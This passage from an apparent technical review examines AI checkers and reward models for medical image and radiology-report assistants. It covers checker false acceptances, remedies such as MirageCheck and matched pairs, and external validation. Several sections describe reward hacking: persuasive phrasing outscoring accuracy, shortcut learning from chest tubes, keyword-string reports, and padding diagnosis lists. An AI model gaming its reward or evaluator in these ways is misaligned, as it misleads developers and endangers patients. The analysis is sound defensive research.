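Jin and colleagues did not test any frontier models, so the 71% figure can't be applied to those models. Frontier models read images better than the six tested, and in *MM-JudgeBias* some of them reacted strongly to a missing or unrelated image. A developer who uses a frontier model as a checker still has to measure its false acceptances.

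### Why using the image is not enough

Jin and colleagues tested whether these failures occurred because the checkers ignored the image. They replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same dataset and type of question. After the swap, the checkers still accepted 66.4% of the answers they had wrongly accepted and 70.4% of those they had correctly accepted. In a separate sample, the figures were 74.3% and 79.6%. The checkers therefore responded to the image, but changing it overturned right and wrong approvals at nearly the same rate. This is a weaker test than a swap matched on labels, because the most similar image may show the same finding, in which case the verdict should not change.

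Another explanation is that seeing a proposed answer sways the checker. When the team hid the answer and had the model solve the question again, 79.0% of the errors recurred in the same or a compatible form. By a stricter count, only 125 of 1,503 wrong answers (8.3%) became right. A model giving the same answer twice is very weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Directing the model to the relevant part of the image did not clearly help either. On images where experts had outlined the relevant structure, marking that region lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of correct answers by 6.4 points. Cropping the image to that region removed more approvals of correct answers than of wrong ones.

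Jin and colleagues conclude that a checker needs the specific observation that would settle the question. They tested this with questions about whether a structure lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half, and gave the models one true coordinate. The share of correct verdicts rose from 48.3% to 57.3% when the coordinate settled the question, and fell to 44.3% when it was irrelevant. This supports their conclusion, but it also shows a more basic weakness, because the models were right only slightly more than half the time even when the coordinate nearly gave them the answer.

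### MirageCheck

The team's remedy, MirageCheck, gives the checker something that a judge gets automatically, which is a second answer to compare with the first. It applies only to answers that the checker has already accepted, and the same model carries out every step. Suppose the assistant answered "pneumothorax" for a patient whose lung has re-expanded but whose chest tube is still in place:

1. **Answer again.** Without seeing the first answer, the model answers the question afresh. This time it answers "chest tube, lung fully expanded".
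2. **Contrast.** The model receives both answers but no image, and writes a neutral question that would separate them: "Do the lung markings reach the chest wall?"
3. **Measure.** In a fresh conversation, the model receives the image and that question but neither answer. It records that the markings reach the chest wall on both sides.
4. **Bind.** The model receives this observation and the two answers in random order, without the image, and picks the answer that the observation supports. Here it picks the second, so MirageCheck withdraws the approval.

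Jin and colleagues compared this with several alternatives. The strongest was Self-Grounded Verification, in which the model describes the image before it sees the proposed answer. The acceptance rates for right answers below are calculated from the published averages:

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain checking | 81% | 71% | 0.10 |
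| Self-Grounded Verification | 74% | 59% | 0.15 |
| MirageCheck | 64% | 45% | 0.20 |

MirageCheck accepted wrong answers at a rate 14.6 percentage points lower than Self-Grounded Verification did. Other averages in the same paper imply a difference of about 19 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

MirageCheck roughly doubled the Youden index, so the improvement isn't just a result of stricter checking. Withdrawing approvals at random would lower both acceptance rates by the same proportion and bring the index closer to zero. Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement either. MirageCheck makes about nine model calls per answer, but in a matched comparison it accepted 55.8% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over nine plain checks accepted 76.0%.

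Even so, a Youden index of 0.20 is low, and the method rejected more than a third of correct answers. On MedXpert-QA, the hardest of the five datasets for plain checking, its balanced accuracy was 51.75%, close to chance. In the five-round experiment, it kept average accuracy at 41.3%, which prevented the decline but did not improve the answers. For MedGemma, false acceptances rose during the loop on three of the five datasets.

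The method also depends on the model giving a different answer the second time and then reading the image correctly. If the model mistakes the edge of the tube for the edge of a collapsed lung, the measurement will confirm the original error.

### Comparing one report with another

Checkers of whole radiology reports usually compare the assistant's draft with a radiologist's report, without using the image. RadGraph F1 extracts the clinical terms and the relations between them from each report and measures the overlap. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to recognise synonyms and detect when one report affirms a finding that the other denies. GREEN uses a language model to find clinically meaningful differences and count them by type. RadFact splits both reports into single findings and checks whether each report supports the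 findings in the other.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, use a simple scoring rule that makes the limits of this approach easy to see. Their model, Jev, estimates the probability that the other report supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The error score is

sum over the draft's statements of (P(contradicted) + P(not addressed)) + sum over the reference's statements of P(not addressed).

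If the draft and the reference contain the same false finding, each supports the other, so the finding adds almost nothing to the score. If both omit a pneumothorax, there is no statement about it to check, however good the language model is. A reward based on such a score misses the same errors.

Even within these limits, agreement with radiologists can mean less than it seems. Huang and colleagues compared several scores with the number of errors that experts had found. They used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau:

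| Score | RadEvalX (100 report pairs) | RadEvalExpert (624 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.573 | 0.398 |
| GREEN | 0.448 | 0.180 |
| Number of findings in the two reports | 0.288 | 0.261 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.227 | 0.014 |

Counting the findings alone beat RadGraph F1 on both datasets and GREEN on one, because longer reports have more room for errors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RadGraph F1, which measures a proportion rather than a number of errors, but any claim of agreement with experts should include this baseline. On a third dataset, ReXVal, *RadMatch* reports a tau of 0.79 for its own grader and 0.63 for GREEN, compared with 0.81 between experts. Schwartz and colleagues found that report length alone had a tau of 0.546 with the error count on ReXVal, which makes GREEN's 0.63 much less impressive.

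A grader's scores can also correlate well without the grader finding the right errors. When Bologna and Wilkens planted errors in reports, the models miscounted them and had particular difficulty with reports that contained several omissions. Schwartz and colleagues tested a report that mentioned no findings, and it outscored a draft by MAIRA-2 in 1.0% to 90.7% of studies, depending on the metric.

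Experts are an uncertain standard too. Two radiologists marked the omissions in 100 AI-written reports for Schwartz and colleagues. Most of the metrics ranked the reports better than chance when judged against the first radiologist's marks, but none did against the second's. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. An audit should therefore choose its standard in advance and report how often the experts agree with each other.

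### Checkers that can ignore one of their inputs

Some newer checkers receive two sources and should accept a statement only if it agrees with both. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) examines checkers that compare a statement with the patient's report and with a cited passage from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site. The usual test removes or replaces the cited passage but leaves the report unchanged, so a checker can pass without using the report. On the paper's main test set, a simple word-matching program that never received the report had an AUC of 0.966, higher than every general language model tested.

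They therefore built pairs with the same statement and citation but different reports. For example, "the heart is not enlarged" is right for one patient and wrong for another. They also trained checkers on examples of both kinds of failure, and set each checker's threshold to accept 90% of properly supported test statements.

Checkers trained without contradicted statements passed the usual test but accepted 83.0% of AI-written statements that the report contradicted, compared with 23.9% for checkers trained on the full set. General language models without special training usually detected conflicts with the report, but they accepted 83.0% of statements that agreed with the report but weren't supported by the citation. The fully trained checkers accepted 16.9% of these.

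Two radiologists confirmed the automatic labels behind these tests, each agreeing with the labels almost as closely as with the other radiologist. However, the checkers' skill on these tests didn't extend to judging whole reports. On 68 ReXVal reports, the share of statements rejected did not correlate significantly with radiologists' error counts for any of the 11 fully trained checkers, while GREEN's score did correlate significantly with those counts.

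Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, took the pairing idea a step further. Their checker, RAD-LINTER, receives a report and an image classifier's scores for nine findings, and flags disagreements between them. In an earlier test with errors inserted into the reports, a model could do well from the report alone. They replaced it with groups of four, which cross two reports with two sets of scores:

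| | High score for atelectasis | Low score for atelectasis |
|---|---|---|
| "No atelectasis" | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| "Atelectasis is present" | Consistent | Inconsistent |

Each report and each set of scores appears once with each verdict, so a checker that uses only one input can't do better than 50%. RAD-LINTER scored 98.5%. The same language model without the extra training scored 52.7%, because it flagged most pairs whether or not they were consistent.

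No clinician checked the labels in this test, and RAD-LINTER's score measures agreement with the classifier, which may be wrong. If the classifier gives a high pneumothorax score because of a chest tube, even a perfect comparison of the report with the classifier's output will flag a report that correctly says there is no pneumothorax.

RadRef, which also estimates findings from the image, has the same vulnerability. Schwartz and colleagues paired reports with other patients' X-rays and found that RadRef's agreement with radiologists fell, so it does use the image. Before weighting, a report that asserts a finding scores the image model's probability minus 0.75, and a report that denies it scores 0.25 minus that probability. If a tube raises the probability of pneumothorax to 0.9 in a patient whose lung has re-expanded, a false report of pneumothorax scores 0.15 and a correct denial scores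 −0.65.

### A higher pass rate can hide more mistakes

Developers often see more answers pass after changing a checker's prompt, but that isn't necessarily an improvement. In *MedGround*, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked computer-written descriptions of regions in medical images. It sometimes rejected valid uses of "left" and "right" on chest X-rays because it didn't apply the display convention described earlier. Explaining the convention in the prompt raised the pass rate for such descriptions from 88.95% to 97.22%.

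The correction was sensible and probably did reduce wrongful rejections, since an earlier step had already compared words such as "left" with the expert outline. But a checker that accepted everything would have a pass rate of 100%. Whether 97.22% is better than 88.95% depends on how many of the descriptions were right. In this invented example, 1,000 descriptions produce nearly the same two pass rates in both cases:

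| | Prompt | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Pass rate | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 right, 20 wrong | Old | 885 | 4 | 88.9% | 0.70 |
| | New | 968 | 4 | 97.2% | 0.79 |
| 900 right, 100 wrong | Old | 849 | 40 | 88.9% | 0.54 |
| | New | 892 | 80 | 97.2% | 0.19 |

In the second case, the new prompt doubles the number of wrong descriptions the checker accepts. Only 900 descriptions are correct, so any checker that accepts 972 must accept at least 72 wrong ones.

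The checker passed some wrong descriptions elsewhere in the project. When three trained annotators reviewed the test set, a majority approved only 78% of the descriptions the checker had passed. Most of the failures were ambiguous descriptions of crowded microscope images, so this figure doesn't measure the checker's error rate on left and right. The developers could have measured that rate directly by swapping "left" and "right" in each valid description and counting how many of the false versions passed.

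### Choosing a checker

A developer has to decide which model to use, whether to show it the image and whether to give it a reference report. Each option invites a particular error:

| Option | Advantage | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the assistant | No second model to run | It approves its own misreadings |
| Different model family | Less bias towards the assistant's mistakes | Both models may still rely on the same cue, such as a chest tube |
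| Image shown | It can catch a fault that no text reveals | It may follow a misleading cue in the image, or approve a plausible answer without using the image |
| Image hidden | Ink, tubes and scanner differences can't mislead it directly | It can't tell whether a plausible statement is true of this patient |
| Reference report supplied | It can detect departures from the radiologist's reading | It approves mistakes that the report shares and rejects true findings that the radiologist missed |
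| No reference report | It can run before a radiologist has read the scan | Nothing independent corrects its own misreading |

For an assistant that answers questions about images, the best starting point is a checker from a different model family with access to the image. In the balanced test by Jin and colleagues, checkers accepted their own wrong answers 6 to 36 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, so changing the model is worthwhile even though it won't remove shared cues. Comparing the answer with a reference report is a useful separate check. If the two checks disagree, a radiologist should look at the case.

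The audit should use wrong answers that the assistant actually gave, because invented ones may be easier to spot. For each, the tester should find a similar patient for whom the same answer is right, and cross the answers and images as Cheng and colleagues crossed reports and scores. Some of the wrong answers should come from cases that separate the disease from a suspected cue, such as a re-expanded lung with the tube still in place. With 200 wrong answers, a measured false-acceptance rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to reject a bad checker but not to estimate the rate for each finding.

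## Using an evaluator as a training reward

When an evaluator supplies the training reward, each wrong answer it accepts becomes more likely next time. Training searches for answers that score well, so it can find the evaluator's weaknesses, including ones nobody knows about. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the model gets no better at the task the reward was meant to measure.

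### How a score changes the assistant

Most of the studies below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, the method works like this:

1. The assistant writes several answers, often 8 or 16, to the same question about the same image.
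2. The evaluator gives each answer a reward.
3. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the assistant's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much each step can change.
5. A penalty discourages the assistant from drifting too far from a saved copy of itself.

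Suppose a patient's lung has re-expanded but the chest tube is still in place. The assistant writes eight answers, and three wrongly report a pneumothorax. A checker that relies on the tube accepts those three and rejects the five correct ones. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each wrong answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each correct one has an advantage of −0.77. After enough patients like this, the assistant will tend to report a pneumothorax whenever it detects a tube, having learned the shortcut from the checker's verdicts alone.

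If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing from that image. But if seven answers score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the last has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1.00. A phrase that the evaluator scores only slightly higher can therefore quickly become common in the assistant's answers.

### When persuasion earns more than accuracy

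Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones, and the assistant earns a reward of 1 for each accepted answer. The 90% is assumed, while the 71% is the average that Jin and colleagues measured when small open models checked their own answers. At these rates, correcting a wrong answer raises the expected reward by 0.19, the checker's Youden index. If more confident phrasing raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 95%, the expected reward for each wrong answer would rise by 0.24 without the assistant reading the image any better.

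For an assistant that starts out right half the time, the expected rewards are:

| Assistant | Answers right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.805 |
| Reads images somewhat better | 60% | 0.824 |
| Reads every image correctly | 100% | 0.900 |
| Reads no better, but phrases its wrong answers persuasively | 50% | 0.925 |

The persuasive assistant receives more reward than the perfect one. In practice an assistant can't identify which of its answers are wrong, so it would use the persuasive phrasing in all of them. If that also raised the acceptance rate for right answers to 95%, right and wrong answers would both receive an average reward of 0.95, and being right would add nothing to the reward.

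If a stricter checker accepted only 20% of wrong answers, becoming right would raise the average reward by 0.70, and phrasing would raise it more only by pushing the acceptance of wrong answers above 90%. The 95% figure is invented, but Zou and colleagues found that judges preferred fuller answers, which suggests that such phrasing exists. It may also be easier to learn than image reading, because the same words can work for every patient.

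### Reward models that learn from the text

Some developers train a dedicated reward model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. With *r* for the model's score, the usual loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer)),

where σ turns the difference into a probability. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained such models on three collections of general images and found that they learned mostly from the text.

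The reward models chose correctly 91.4% of the time on new pairs from the collection they had trained on, but averaged 68.1% on pairs from the other two collections. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy on the familiar collection by only 1.2 points, so the images had contributed very little there.

The POVID collection shows how this can happen. Its makers produced the worse answers by inserting errors into good ones, and the insertions often described things the question hadn't asked about. A reward model could spot these without the image, and the text-only version scored 99.5% on POVID. The version trained with images fell to 47.8% on one of the other collections, slightly worse than guessing. Text-only accuracy stayed high when Li and colleagues balanced the answer lengths, so length was not the main clue.

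They also divided the unfamiliar pairs by whether a text-only reward model got them right. The model with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. A gap this large suggests both models relied on the same clues in the text, although some of those pairs may be mislabelled or hard for any model.

Their remedy is to train a text-only model alongside the main one and use it to find the pairs that need the image. Each pair's loss in the main model is multiplied by

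weight = L(text only) / (L(with image) + L(text only)).

Suppose the main model gives the better answer a probability of 70%, for a loss of 0.36. If the text-only model gives it 90%, the text-only loss is 0.11 and the weight is 0.23. If the text-only model gives it 20%, the loss is 1.61 and the weight is 0.82. The main model therefore learns over three times as much from a pair that the text-only model gets wrong. After training, the developer discards the text-only model.

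This shortcut-aware loss raised accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also helped the reward model choose the best of 64 answers. On one benchmark, selecting with an ordinary reward model trained on the RLHF-V collection gave worse results than no selection (39.9 compared with 43.4), while the shortcut-aware version scored 44.5. The accuracy results are better evidence, because GPT-4o graded the selected answers and Zou and colleagues found that it made little use of images as a judge.

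For medical images, the method misses visual shortcuts. A text-only model can't detect a chest tube, so it will fail on pairs that the tube would solve. The loss will then give those pairs more weight and may strengthen the tube shortcut.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers can also reward answers that match a fixed key instead of using a learned evaluator. Phrasing then doesn't affect the reward, but a correct guess based on the question alone gets the same reward as a correct reading of the image, because only the answer is compared with the key.

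*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, March 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained with this kind of reward on medical text questions, and one trained on questions with images. Each version answered 400 questions from four medical benchmarks with the real image, a grey image, and a random image from the same benchmark.

| Measure | Original | Trained on text | Trained with images |
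|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the real image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Visual reliance score: accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the random one | 12.7 points | 10.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Blank drop: accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the grey one | 13.0 points | 11.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Image sensitivity: share of answers that change when the random image replaces the real one | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |

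Training with images raised accuracy but lowered image sensitivity. Accuracy rose by only 9 questions out of 400, which could be chance. Sensitivity fell by more, about 34 questions, but the published figures imply that about half of that drop came from the model switching less often from one wrong answer to another. A model can switch less often simply by becoming more consistent.

The results on PMC-VQA, the benchmark from which the training questions with images were taken, are more convincing. Accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the real image, but from 25% to 44% with a random image. With 100 questions per benchmark, a 19-point rise is unlikely to be chance. Much of what the model learned must therefore have been patterns in the questions and answers.

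Zafar and colleagues also measured how often a model described something in the image but gave the same answer when the image was swapped for a random one. They call this the hallucinated visual reasoning rate, and it was 38–43%. The name overstates the finding, because a random image may have the same correct answer as the original.

### Rewarding whole reports

For radiology reports there is no single correct wording, so developers often use one of the report metrics as the reward. Gundersen and colleagues trained RadVLM, a chest X-ray model, with four different metrics and scored the resulting reports on all of them. These are some of the results:

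| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reward training) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 characters |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 characters |
| RadCliQ, a combination of several metrics | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 characters |
| BERTScore, which compares meaning word by word | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 characters |
| GLEU, which measures shared phrases | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 characters |

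With RadGraph F1 as the reward, the reports shrank to less than half their length. CheXbert F1 fell from 49.0 to 34.1, so the labels extracted from them matched the radiologist's report much less well. A developer who tracked only RadGraph F1 would have seen a small improvement. Each of the other three rewards raised RadGraph F1 more than the RadGraph F1 reward did, although that reward used a stricter version of the metric than the evaluation.

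RadGraph F1 can also give credit for text that no doctor would accept. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) compares two candidate reports for a normal chest X-ray. The readable report scored 0.500, while a string of repeated keywords, such as "lungs", "clear" and "effusion", scored 0.750. This shows a weakness in the metric, but it doesn't show that training always leads to keyword strings.

Guo and colleagues instead chose BLEU-4, which measures shared four-word sequences, as their reward. Before reward training, BLEU-4 agreed 75.6% of the time with a metric based on disease labels about whether a report was above or below its group's average. That is reasonable support for their choice, although ROUGE-L, a similar measure, did no better than chance in Schwartz and colleagues' comparison.

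An evaluator that recognises synonyms and related diagnoses avoids some of these problems but creates others. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model to list possible diagnoses for pathology cases. A larger language model checked whether the list contained the right one. The trained model learned to add rare diseases to its list for every case, including some that were impossible for the patient's sex. It also benefited from vague diagnoses, because the checker accepted a broad category as a match for many diseases.

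Hua and colleagues added a penalty for contradictions and a test for vagueness. The test uses the alternative diagnoses that doctors considered and rejected, which many published cases list. A proposed diagnosis that also matches most of these alternatives is too broad to count as correct. But only 384 of the 959 training cases had such a list, and the main experiments don't show how much the penalty contributed.

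### Rewarding the location of a finding

A grounded reward also checks where in the image the model claims to have found something. Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, had a model draw a box around each region of the chest and describe it before writing the report. The reward has two parts:

reward = location score + findings score, if the location score is above 0.25.

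The location score is the overlap between the model's box and the reference box, divided by the total area they cover. The findings score is RadGraph F1 for the description of that region. When the location score was the only reward, the model drew good boxes but copied the same finding into different regions. With only the findings score, a correct description could earn credit even when attached to the wrong region.

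Combining the two raised RadGraph F1 for the finished reports to 23.73, from 21.18 with neither. But the result depended heavily on the threshold, and at 0.5 the score was 20.21. Musinguzi and colleagues also report that using the findings score alone gave 20.27, which is lower than using neither. That result is identical on all five metrics to the one for a threshold of zero, so it may not be a separate experiment.

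A correct box is also limited evidence that the model used the image to identify the finding. The lungs and heart are in roughly the same place on most chest X-rays, so a model can often draw an acceptable box based on their usual position and then guess the finding. Location rewards should be more informative for a small nodule, which could be anywhere in the lung.

### A checklist trained by a checker

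The most careful test of a checker as a medical reward appeared in October 2026. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, divided the task between two models:

1. A checklist model receives a chest X-ray and marks 12 findings as present or absent. It never receives the report sentence under test, so the sentence can't influence what it writes.
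2. A checking model receives the checklist and the sentence, but not the X-ray, and decides whether the checklist supports the sentence.
3. The checklist earns a reward of 1 if the verdict agrees with the report-derived label, and 0 otherwise. Only the checklist model learns.

The training X-rays came in matched pairs whose labels agreed on 11 findings and differed on the one in the sentence being checked. "No pleural effusion", for example, would be true for one patient and false for the other. If both X-rays get the same checklist, the checker gives the same verdict for both and is right about only one. Phrasing that makes the checker accept more sentences, whatever the image, raises the expected reward for one X-ray by as much as it lowers it for the other. The sum of the pair's expected rewards, minus 1, equals the Youden index, so the average reward can rise only if the checklists distinguish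 the two images.

This did not prevent every kind of reward hacking. In an early version, a checklist with invalid formatting received no reward, and the model learned to format its checklists properly while its findings barely changed. Vosoughi and colleagues solved this by having software repair each checklist before the checker read it. The software also put the findings in a fixed order and marked any the model had left out as absent. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes related problems in text-only medical questions, where models put the answer inside the reasoning section or the reasoning outside it.

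After three training runs, the checklists were evaluated on 273 pairs from new patients, using three checkers. One was the checker used in training, a frozen copy of Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that training had started from. The other two, MedGemma and a simple rule that compared the sentence with the mark on the checklist, were not used in training.

| Checker | Youden index before training | Gain (95% interval) | Change in false alarms (upper bound) |
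|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 3.3 | 12.6 (6.9 to 18.2) | −2.7 (1.9) |
| MedGemma | 2.2 | 11.8 (5.2 to 18.6) | +3.4 (8.8) |
| Training checker | 4.0 | 6.6 (2.3 to 11.0) | +6.8 (11.2) |

All figures are percentages or percentage points. A false alarm means rejecting a sentence that agrees with the label. Before reading any of these checklists, the team decided that the training would pass only if both new checkers gained at least 5 points and the upper bound on each one's increase in false alarms was at most 5 points. MedGemma's upper bound was 8.8 points. The training therefore failed, because the data could not rule out an increase of more than 5 points.

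The gains are real but small. The final Youden index under the rule was about 16 out of a possible 100. A simpler method, in which a model read the sentence and then reasoned about the X-ray, scored 16.1 with far fewer false alarms than the trained checklists had under the same checker. In a single run on other patients, training the checklist model directly on the labels improved it more than the reward did.

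Training was also uneven across findings. For edema and pleural effusion, 42–48% of the groups of sampled checklists had differing rewards. For pneumothorax, lung lesions and fractures, only 2–4% did, so the model got almost no training on them. In two of the three runs, the model ended up marking an enlarged heart on every image.

### What a missing finding means

The checklists showed their smallest gain on the training checker's scores, which is surprising because a model usually does best on the measure it trained for. Findings omitted from the checklists explain much of this result. During training, the software entered omitted findings as absent, so the checker always scored a complete list. In the evaluation, it scored the checklists as the model had written them. The three trained models listed an average of 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 of the 12 findings, compared with 10.4 before training.

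When a list doesn't mention effusion, a checker has to decide whether "no pleural effusion" is supported. Vosoughi and colleagues tested eight checking models on such sentences, all of which agreed with the label. Gemma-3-4B accepted 1% of the sentences, the training checker 64%, MedGemma 79% and Phi-4-mini 97%.

They then converted saved checklists from 237 development pairs to the format used in training and had both checkers read them again. The gain from training rose from 3.8 to 6.0 points under the training checker and fell from 7.0 to 3.1 under MedGemma. The model and its checklists were the same, so the format changed the difference between the two estimates by 6.2 points (2.0 to 10.5), although neither checker's own change was clearly different from zero. On new patients the difference changed by 7.7 points, mostly because of the added absences.

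When the team penalised omissions, the model listed all 12 findings every time, but its checklists distinguished the images no better, since filling in a blank is easier than reading the X-ray. Instead of adding a penalty, a developer should decide what a missing finding means, tell every checker, and report the results both ways if the choice changes the conclusion. The instruction alone isn't enough, because the checkers here still differed after being told that an unlisted finding was absent.

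### Which remedies to use

Matched pairs address the most basic problem, that an assistant can earn more reward by being persuasive, but only if the right verdict comes from something other than the checker's own reading of the image. If a checker relies on chest tubes and its readings determine the right verdict, pairing the images won't remove that reliance. Vosoughi and colleagues used report-derived labels, which are imperfect but don't depend on the checker.

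As in the swap tests, the pairs should also match on any suspected cue, such as the scanner or the patient's position. To discourage the tube shortcut, a developer could pair patients who all have a tube, only half of whom still have a pneumothorax. Reporting a pneumothorax whenever there is a tube would then earn no more reward than always giving the same answer.

A checker from another model family is useful mainly for detecting a problem. Using one to reread the saved checklists took minutes on one graphics processor, while each training run took 13 to 17 hours of processor time. A gain is suspect if it appears only under the training checker, and better supported if it appears under both, although both may rely on the same cue. The second checker also loses its independence if developers repeatedly use it to choose which version of the assistant to keep.

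Adding an image test to the reward does not always work. CORAL received extra reward for changing its answer when the image changed, but it changed fewer answers after training than before. Rewards based on location are more specific, but they need region outlines that most datasets lack.

Another option is to choose training examples that need the image. *ViCoR* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes the change that each example would make to the model's weights, then repeats the calculation with an average of all the images in place of the real one. An example scores higher if the two results differ, because similar results mean the model can learn the answer from the text. The method also favors concise answers with standard medical terms, and a varied set of examples.

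Gan and colleagues used the best-scoring 20% of three datasets to train Qwen3-VL-4B and tested it on four outside benchmarks:

| Training data | All examples | Random 20% | ViCoR's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMeX-ThinkVG | 62.3 | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| S-Chain | 62.5 | 50.4 | 63.1 |
| CXR-CounterFact | 61.6 | 62.1 | 65.3 |

Matching or beating the full dataset with a fifth of the examples is a good result, though cleaner answers may account for some of it. These experiments used ordinary training on example answers, so it is unknown whether the selection would also help when training with a reward. Like the shortcut-aware loss, ViCoR misses shortcuts within the image, because an example that a model can solve from the chest tube also appears to need the image.

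A developer who has to use a checker as the reward should start with matched pairs and a low false-acceptance rate. They should save the assistant's answers throughout training, have other checkers grade them, and repeat the image swaps at each stage. They should also have a sample of the answers whose rewards rose most read by radiologists, who would immediately notice a 93-character report or a list of rare diseases, even if the reward was still rising.

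## Validating the assistant and its evaluator at other hospitals

A developer can run all the tests described so far on one hospital's archive. External validation means testing a model on patients from a hospital, period or population not represented in the training data. It can expose a shortcut that no one thought to look for, provided the cue changes in the new data.

The word "validation" is ambiguous because in machine learning a "validation set" often means part of the original data, held back for tuning the model. *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) examined this problem in medical imaging studies. A tester should therefore always check where the patients came from.

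### Place, time and population

| What changes | What a fall in performance can reveal | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Place: another hospital or department | Reliance on the scanner, side markers or local reporting habits | Cues that both places share |
| Time: later patients at the same hospital | Reliance on equipment, software or treatment that has since changed | Cues that have stayed the same |
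| Population: patients of another age, background or severity of illness | Reliance on what was typical of the original patients | Equipment cues, if the scanners are the same |

Results can differ between a test on patients from a later period and a test at another place. *Performance of deep learning to detect mastoiditis using multiple conventional radiographs* had a separate test set for each. Giving the model two X-ray views of the bone behind the ear, instead of the front view alone, clearly improved the AUC for the later patients, but at the other place the improvement was within the margin of error.

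A single test may also cover only some of the changes a model will face. *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* tested models on a large, diverse population in Los Angeles, but all the images came from one manufacturer's machines. Other studies change the place, period and population at once, which is realistic but makes it hard to tell which change caused a drop in performance.

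### How often researchers test elsewhere, and what they find

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms with both internal and external results. Of these, 70 (81%) performed worse on the external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). Zech's pneumonia network, whose AUC fell by about 0.12, would belong to this last group. No characteristic of the studies predicted how much performance fell.

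Other reviews found smaller average falls. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, which covered studies from 2015 to 2019, found an average fall of 6% in 77 studies, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% fall. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found a median fall in AUC of about 0.03, but only six studies met their criteria, and only four of those reported AUCs for both settings.

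One of the six shows why AUC is not enough. When a detector of neck fractures was tested on a group of older trauma patients, its sensitivity barely changed (from 85% to 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. A hospital would notice many more false alarms.

The share of studies with any external test depends heavily on which studies a review includes. It was 40 of 213 (18.8%) in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* and 69 of 91 (75.8%) in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, both published in 2026. Most of the 40 brain-tumor studies had just trained on one public benchmark and tested on another, such as the 2020 and 2021 editions of the same collection, which may share patients.

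Language models have had less external testing. *Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology* found external validation in 15 of 67 studies (22%). *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found that 71 of 109 studies that tested models on radiology cases used public datasets, and none of them reworded the cases, so some models may have been trained on the same text.

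Clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not establish that a device works at other hospitals. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) examined the public documents for 717 radiology devices and found clinical testing for only 208 (29%). Only 56 (8%) had testing with a human operator, and 33 (5%) had prospective testing, which follows new patients instead of using old records. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) counted a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices (55.9%). About three-quarters of those devices were also for radiology, so the two reviews must have used different definitions. Neither review gives the share of devices tested at a hospital that supplied no training data.

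### Three assistants at three hospitals

*Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) is the most detailed recent comparison for assistants. Yu, Wang and colleagues asked MedGemma, LLaVA-Med and the chest X-ray specialist model CheXagent about six findings, using X-rays from MIMIC-CXR in Boston, the OpenI archive in the United States and PadChest in Spain.

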